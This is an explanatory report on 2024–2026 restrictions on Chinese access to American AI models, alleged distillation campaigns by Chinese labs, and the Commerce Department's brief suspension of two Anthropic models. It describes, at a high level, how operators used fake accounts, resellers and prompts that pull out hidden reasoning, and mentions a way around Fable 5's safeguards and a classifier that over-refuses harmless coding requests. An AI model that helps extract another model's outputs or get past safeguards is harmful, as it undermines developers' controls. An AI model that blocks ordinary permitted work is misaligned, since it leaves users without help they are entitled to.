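### Whether the government asked for these steps

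There is no public evidence that the US government asked for any of these changes, though officials may have done so privately. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models* mentions OpenAI's 2024 block together with the government's January 2024 proposal on cloud customers. That proposal did not cover API customers, so it would not have required OpenAI to block anyone. The Treasury had also proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies a few days before OpenAI's email, but those did not cover sales of access. Either proposal could have made a cautious company more nervous about its Chinese traffic.

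When Anthropic adopted its ownership rule, BIS had no rule against ordinary API sales to Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic called for strong export controls in its announcement and did not mention any government request. The ownership rule had a government precedent. Since 2023, BIS had applied its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

Microsoft's October 2024 change is the clearest case of a company acting on a legal requirement, apparently a Chinese one. Anthropic also cited legal obligations as one reason for its identity checks but did not specify them.

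Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls under President Biden, told the Financial Times that nobody should provide the most advanced models to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. He complained that the Trump administration talked about beating China in AI but had not used export controls to slow it down. As of July 2026, Chinese companies abroad that broke Anthropic's ban were reportedly violating its terms but not American or Chinese law.

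### Chinese providers and the resale market

Chinese AI companies treated OpenAI's 2024 block as a sales opportunity. Within a day or so of OpenAI's email, Alibaba and Zhipu AI posted notices inviting developers to switch, BNN Bloomberg reported. Tencent and Baidu offered discounts and "migration" plans, according to Tom's Hardware, and Zhipu added training and consulting.

Switching could be fairly easy because several Chinese providers accepted requests in nearly the same format as OpenAI. A developer might have to change little more than the API address and the model's name, then test whether the answers were still good enough. Getting good enough answers was the hard part if the app relied on something GPT-4 did better than its Chinese competitors.

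Pandaily called the block a heavy blow to developers who had built applications on OpenAI's API. It is hard to tell how many products permanently lost their model, since businesses could move to Azure and others could choose a Chinese provider. Because of Anthropic's rule, ByteDance removed Claude from its coding tool Trae in November 2025, but users could still choose models from other developers.

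The restrictions also helped create a market in which brokers sell Chinese customers access to models that the developers refuse to sell them. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Haidian, a Beijing district full of universities and technology companies. One occupant said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in this business. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reported in October 2026 that the market had grown rapidly.

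Estimates of the market's size vary widely. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) puts the number of servers passing on such requests at 80,000 in its headline but at over 10,800 in its summary. The two figures may count different things. Even the lower one suggests an organized trade rather than casual account sharing. But a count of servers does not show how many people buy access or how much they use it, and one office building in a technology district is a poor guide to the rest of China.

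## The dispute over Chinese developers training on American models' answers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and the US government say that some buyers in this resale market are Chinese AI companies. These companies allegedly collect answers from American models in bulk and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. Chinese officials defend the practice as a standard technique, and specialists disagree about how much of China's recent progress it explains.

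The case for export controls depends partly on how much a rival can gain by training on a model's answers. If the answers let a rival reproduce most of the model's abilities, then keeping the weights at home and limiting the chips needed to train a model from scratch both protect less than they seem to. If the answers only speed up part of the work, weights and chips are still the more important things to control.

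### From prompts to a trained model

A developer whose model is bad at repairing software, for example, starts by collecting or generating thousands of software-repair prompts. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad answers, which is fairly easy for code because a program can test each repair. Finally, it trains its own model, the "student", on the prompts and the remaining answers.

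During this training, the student reads a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software adjusts the student's weights to make the token that the teacher actually wrote more likely. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss, which has one term for each token:

loss = −Σ log p(token)

Here p is the probability the student gave the teacher's token. With natural logarithms, a token the student gave a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it gave a 90% probability adds 0.1. After enough examples, the student answers new prompts on the subject much as the teacher would.

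Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown think tank CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, traces distillation to a 2015 Google paper on image and speech recognition. There, the student model learned from all the probabilities the teacher model gave to possible answers. If the teacher is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 6%, a student trained on both numbers learns that Lyon is a plausible mistake. An API customer usually gets only the answer "Paris", without the probabilities.

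Answers also teach the student model only about the subjects of the prompts, while someone who holds the weights has every ability of the original model. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but not steal a whole model.

But a small number of good answers can improve a model a lot. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. They used the examples to further train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 questions,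 with reasoning and answers from a Google model. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics exam rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it think for longer.

A model's reasoning is useful for training another model because it shows the steps as well as the result. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide it or show only a summary, partly to stop rivals from copying it. Someone who wants the hidden reasoning therefore has to trick the model into revealing it or ask it to reconstruct the steps afterwards.

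A developer can also use the stronger model (the teacher) to grade the weaker one (the student). The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt, and the developer trains the student to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. The student can improve this way without copying any of the teacher's text.

### Ordinary, licensed and forbidden uses

AI companies routinely distill their own models. Toner notes that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics often train experimental models on commercial models' answers, and the industry largely accepts this as long as the academics aren't building a competitor.

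Some owners explicitly allow anyone to train other models on their models' answers. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under a license that permits this. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, early in fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lawful distillation therefore also transfers Chinese work to American developers.

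OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models, and they separately limit where customers may be. A Shanghai shipping company that asks Claude to fix its billing software breaks Anthropic's regional rules but isn't distilling Claude, which would mean training another model on its answers. A Texas startup that trains a rival to Claude on Claude's answers breaks the rule on competing models, even though Anthropic serves the United States. The Chinese developers accused of distillation allegedly broke both rules, often using accounts opened under false names.

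Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime, and distillation itself is not illegal. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports new legislation, argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against coordinated extraction on an industrial scale. Calling distillation theft is also awkward because OpenAI's own terms give customers ownership of the answers they buy, and because American developers trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. After Anthropic's accusations in February 2026, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

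### The companies' accusations

The public dispute began in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek but did not publish it. Wildeford recounts in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same accusation on Fox News.

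DeepSeek gave its fullest reply that September, in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It said the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model might have learned from them indirectly. But it said it had not deliberately added such answers in the last stage of the base model's training. Outsiders can't check this without the training data.

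OpenAI repeated its accusation in a February 2026 letter to the House committee on competition with China. It said it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" through new and disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The same week, Google reported frequent attempts to copy Gemini but did not say who was responsible, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* notes.

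In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence", using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some of Moonshot's requests carried data that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

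This is detailed evidence that employees of the three companies used Claude heavily, but Anthropic did not publish the logs or explain how it decided which exchanges counted as distillation. It also couldn't see what the companies did with most of the answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade other answers, and to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form safe from censorship. That does not look like the routine testing AI companies do on their competitors' models, although testing could account for the number of exchanges. Six tests of 500 programming tasks, with 50 exchanges per task, would match DeepSeek's total. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are harder to explain as tests. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not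 immediately respond to Reuters.

Anthropic's later counts were much higher. In June it told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. Either the traffic surged after the first count, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the September accusation.

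The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covered seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes the methods. Alibaba's operators made Claude lay out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then trained three versions of Qwen on the results. Zhipu, which sells its GLM models abroad under the name Z.ai, rotated 273 accounts to extract reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and clean it up for training.

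Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge, CyberScoop reports. According to Infobae, Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days and presented Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's. DeepSeek selected requests from people using its models through outside programming tools and sent them to Claude Opus. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, 80 times its entire February count for the company. Real customers' questions make good training prompts, but these exchanges also served customers, so their number doesn't show how many training examples DeepSeek obtained.

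Some of the evidence comes from Chinese documents rather than American companies' logs. For an investigation published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Documents like these confirm that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, but they don't show that the developers' best models depend on those answers.

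### The security agencies' advisory

The U.S. government made its strongest accusation on September 8, 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

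The agencies listed which American models each company had used and for which skills, such as software engineering, mathematics and legal work. They also described the methods, including resold access, premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They did not publish logs or say how they had identified the companies.

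Some of the details are puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first published those models in December 2024 and January 2025, before Claude 3.7, Grok 4 or GPT-5 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, but GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which is late for "mid-2025". The list for DeepSeek also leaves out o1, the model people most often accused DeepSeek of copying to make R1.

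The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a license that does not forbid training on its answers. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Two days later, Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable or its Mythos-class models. According to Infobae, the company that targeted Fable was Zhipu, which soon gave up and moved to an older model. The agencies may have had evidence from other companies, such as cloud providers. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the advisory's exact claims, but they don't undermine its basic finding that the six companies used American models.

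The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' work. That doesn't follow, because a company can spend a lot of effort on something that improves its model only a little. To measure how much distillation contributed, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, and only the Chinese companies have the data to do that.

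Moonshot told Chinese media that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture and denied that the gains came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A changed architecture does not rule out training on Claude's answers as well. OpenAI linked some attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

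When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, an American official told Reuters. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but they don't tell companies to use American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection of its answers.

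### How much distillation explains

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length, so any estimate of scale is rough. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, the 16 million exchanges reported in February produced 32 billion tokens. That total, for all three companies together, is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train one model, V3. The table also gives the result for answers of 10,000 tokens, which is more realistic for long chains of reasoning or large pieces of code, and shows each total as a percentage of V3's training data.

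| Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Number | At 2,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.3 billion (0.002%) | 1.5 billion (0.01%) |
| Three companies, February report | 16 million | 32 billion (0.2%) | 160 billion (1.1%) |
| DeepSeek, two weeks of July | 12.1 million | 24 billion (0.2%) | 121 billion (0.8%) |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 46 billion (0.3%) | 230 billion (1.6%) |
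| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion (2%) | 1.5 trillion (10%) |

Newer models often use more data. Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, published in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, and the highest figure for Alibaba falls to about 4% of that total. The true amounts could be smaller, because the companies surely discarded some answers and used Claude for other work. They could also be larger, because Anthropic can't count what it failed to detect or what the companies took from OpenAI and Google.

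Distilled answers were probably a small part of these models' training data by volume, but a small amount of data can matter a great deal in the later stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns language, facts and basic skills from trillions of tokens of mostly ordinary text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools, and a much smaller amount of carefully chosen material can make a big difference. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples to fine-tune V3. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were nearly nine times that number, so MiniMax could have discarded most of them and still had enough for this stage. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges equaled only a tenth of the number of examples used to fine-tune V3.

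DeepSeek's R1 paper compared two ways of improving a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes, the Qwen model solved 47% of the problems on the same mathematics exam that Muennighoff used. When DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's answers, it solved 73%. For a developer with a decent small model, training on a stronger model's answers therefore worked much better than reinforcement learning. But someone had to build R1 first, and DeepSeek concluded that going further would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

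The student models in both experiments had already learned a lot of mathematics. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found much smaller gains from training weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked these models, which picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but the models barely improved on tasks that the answers hardly covered. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models. The study used 2023 models and answers without long reasoning, but it helps explain why distillation can't replace pretraining.

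Researchers have also looked for traces of distillation in finished models. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Sunbowen Lee and colleagues (2025) prompted models to draw out inconsistent claims about who made them, and compared their answers with those of GPT-4o. They found signs of heavy distillation in most well-known models, both Chinese and American, but not in Claude, Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao. The method can't distinguish deliberate collection of a model's answers from ChatGPT text picked up from the open web, so its results are weak evidence that any developer broke another's terms.

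The agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. They were partly right, but DeepSeek had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The distilled answers themselves may have been cheap. Even 150,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would have cost about $113,000 at $75 per million tokens, the list price of answers from Anthropic's most expensive model in mid-2025. DeepSeek may have saved much more by not having to create similar data itself, but nobody has published a good estimate of that saving.

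Officials and specialists disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described it as one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic claims that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but that this is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She points to their own innovations and to other ways secrets spread, such as hacking and employees changing jobs.

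Toner's position fits the numbers best. Chinese companies trained models in GPT-3's class before they could have gained much from its answers, and they still need their own data, chips and engineers for pretraining. Distillation better explains fast improvements in particular skills, such as programming, which Anthropic said in its February report that all three companies had targeted. Distillation may also be becoming more important, because the volumes in 2026 were far higher than any reported for 2025.

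Anthropic uses distillation to defend chip controls. It argues that people who take Chinese progress as proof that the controls failed are overlooking the help from American models, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The first point is reasonable if the help was substantial. The second depends on the method. Collecting answers takes almost no computing power, and training on them can take little. BIS's 2025 rule used a formula of six operations per parameter per token. By that formula, training a model like V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, once on 32 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of V3's main training run. Reinforcement learning with an American model grading the answers can take far more, because the model being trained has to produce huge numbers of attempts on its developer's chips.

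American companies' countermeasures in 2026 included better detection, shared intelligence and changes that make answers less useful for training. They provided a partial test of whether Chinese developers depended heavily on distillation, because if they did, development of their new models should have slowed. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of these safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This account supports the view that distillation matters, but it comes from one anonymous source, and new limits on overseas computing also threatened GLM-5.5. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model, that month.

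Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would probably affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than chip limits would, because they hamper post-training of the models released between flagships. He said limits on computing power would do more damage to the pretraining of flagship models.

### The White House memo and the House bill

The government began to respond in April 2026. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation", according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns and promised to work with American companies to identify them, Newsday reported. He named no companies. He conceded that the resulting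 models do not match the full abilities of the American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

Kratsios and Anthropic both argued that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards that American developers add. A student model trained only on useful answers doesn't learn when to refuse. But the memo's term "stripping" safeguards is misleading, because the student never had them. Its developer decides whether to add safeguards, as it would for a model it trained without American help. The stronger argument is that distillation gives a careless developer a more capable model sooner.

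The memo created no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS, called on the White House to say publicly which legal powers it would use, and suggested the Entity List and a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on penalties the day before the memo, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* records the vote as 43 to 0. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had introduced the bill as H.R. 8283 on April 15. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the government 180 days to assess who had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list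 of attackers, and the Commerce Department would decide whether to put them on the Entity List, according to PolicyRisk. The president could also freeze their property.

The bill defines an extraction attack as unauthorized use of a closed model's abilities to train or improve another model. The definition applies only if the user also evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broke terms that specifically prohibit such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of requests, such as many coordinated accounts asking about the same skill. Training that complies with the owner's terms would be exempt.

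This would give private contracts a role in deciding who faces government sanctions. Training on Claude's answers in a way that Anthropic allowed would be legal, but if Anthropic later changed its terms, the same training could put a foreign company on a government list. The definition covers any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, not only those in China, so it could include a French startup that trained a coding assistant on Claude's answers, but not an American startup that did the same.

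FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors a hard line on China, supported the bill as a way to close a loophole in the chip controls. The group argued that developers who can't buy enough chips copy American models instead of training their own. The Center for Data Innovation also wanted a law but asked for narrower wording so that the bill would not discourage legitimate research. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that the export controls then in force did not cover unauthorized distillation.

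Putting a company on the Entity List would not by itself solve that problem, because under BIS's older reading of its rules, OpenAI could still legally sell the company ordinary answers. Blocking the company's property under sanctions law would stop those sales too.

By June 2026 a panel of officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba was already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and was contesting the listing in court, but eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* treats the listing as separate from Anthropic's accusations.

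On July 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that when covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Reuters still quoted this as a threat in mid-November, just before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Neither that report nor VOA's article of December 3 mentions a company that the government had penalized for distillation. H.R. 8283 had not passed either chamber by late April, and neither article mentions a new law on distillation.

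## Washington stops foreign access to two Anthropic models, June and July 2026

Before June 2026, the US government had not told any developer which foreigners could use a closed model, except when enforcing sanctions. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

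### From the executive order to the shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos to a small group of companies and institutions through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic thought the model was too good at finding such flaws to release more widely. By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

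On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department kept its powers under older export control law.

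Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When they block a question about hacking, for example, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

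Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a license, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer.

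Anthropic disabled both models that night. Its other models stayed available, and some Glasswing members kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | The public, where Anthropic offers service | A small number of Glasswing partners |
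| June 12 | Commerce required a license for all foreign persons | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Commerce exempted trusted partners for Mythos 5 | No customers | More than 100 approved American institutions, as Anthropic restored their access |
| June 30 | Commerce lifted both controls | The public again, from July 1 | Approved American organizations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government |

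### Why Americans lost the models too

Lutnick's letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and serving even one foreign user without a license could have brought penalties.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking requests from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic had started asking for government ID in April, but only from some consumer accounts. Even a passport would not always have shown whether someone was allowed to use Fable 5, because the export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. A French engineer with a green card could have kept using the model, while a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Business users were harder still to check,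 because a bank that bought access through the API might have had hundreds of foreign employees, and an app maker might not have known the nationality of any of its users.

Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. The shutdown did make the order far more visible, but the practical explanation is convincing by itself, since no company could have checked the citizenship of so many users in one evening. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, a change HSF Kramer presumes was meant to comply.

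R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse of numbered machines that inspectors can count. The shutdown is a counterexample, because a closed model's chokepoint is the developer's servers, and Anthropic cut off users worldwide within hours. But the government had no equally quick way to cut off only the people it was worried about.

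### What the order changed for China

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China and Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. The order therefore had the most effect on users Anthropic had allowed, such as a hospital in Toronto, a programmer in Nairobi, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

The order could still have affected China in a few ways. Before the order, an account in Shenzhen broke Anthropic's terms but not American export law as BIS had interpreted it. Under the order, supplying that account without a license could have been a crime, which gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to find customers using false names. The order also covered Chinese citizens who lived and worked in places Anthropic served, including any on its own staff. And it covered foreign companies that did business in China but had no Chinese owner, so Anthropic's ownership rule allowed them.

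The shutdown also cut off Chinese buyers who had been reaching Fable 5 through resellers, because it applied to everyone. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, a reseller with a borrowed American account could have kept selling access. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic later said Zhipu had used to collect training material, remained on sale throughout.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing, and its technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction.

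On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex to the letter. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list has more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

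Four days later he lifted the license requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

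Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) complains that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing back the controls and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The law firm has an interest in the dispute because it represented a company that sued over the order, but the reported terms support its complaint. Anthropic could not have worked out from the phrase "should circumstances change" what would trigger another shutdown.

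Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the agreement in more detail. Anthropic promised government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also refuses more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests.

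Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted after June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described both models as available again to the users who had them before the order. Later in July, the National Law Review described Mythos as still limited to approved American institutions. Anthropic's announcement explains most of the difference. The company said the export controls on both models had been lifted, but that it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organizations and was coordinating with the government to add other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

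Commerce no longer required a license for Mythos 5, and no published rule stopped Anthropic from giving it to a partner in London. Anthropic had always meant to keep this version from the public, and it was now letting the government help decide which partners to add. This was formally the company's decision, but Lutnick had just reserved the power to reimpose the controls, so adding a partner that officials opposed would have been risky.

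### The two legal grounds

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited for the June 12 letter was Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

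Lutnick used section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to require a license for every foreign person. The section lets BIS tell an exporter that it needs a license for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. For example, if a server maker sold to a dealer in Dubai that BIS suspected of supplying Russian military intelligence, BIS could require a license for further sales to that dealer.

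Some lawyers thought the government had a case. The export lawyer Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Three days after the order, before the letter's text was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the legal objections concern how far Commerce stretched that framework.

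#### Whether a model is controlled technology

Mayer Brown says the order may be the first time the department has treated a model itself, not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology by what it is needed for, but Lutnick did not say which controlled product Fable 5 is needed to make or use.

Rozenshtein observes that the weights are the part of a model that most easily fits this definition, but API customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. It could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

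Rozenshtein also says some of the model's answers might count as technology. If someone gets Fable 5 to produce information necessary for building controlled hacking tools, Anthropic has arguably sent them something that the EAR cover. This is the government's best argument on this point because it doesn't depend on treating a customer as having received the whole model. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter was about the models, not particular answers. To justify banning every answer, including recipes and tax advice, the government would have to claim that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

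#### Whether remote use is an export

BIS had treated the remote use of software as a service outside the export rules in its three opinions on cloud computing, issued between 2009 and 2014. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. Alasdair Phillips-Robins puts the objection most bluntly in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (2026), arguing that there was no export to restrict. The Remote Access Security Act, which was still before Congress, also suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote use.

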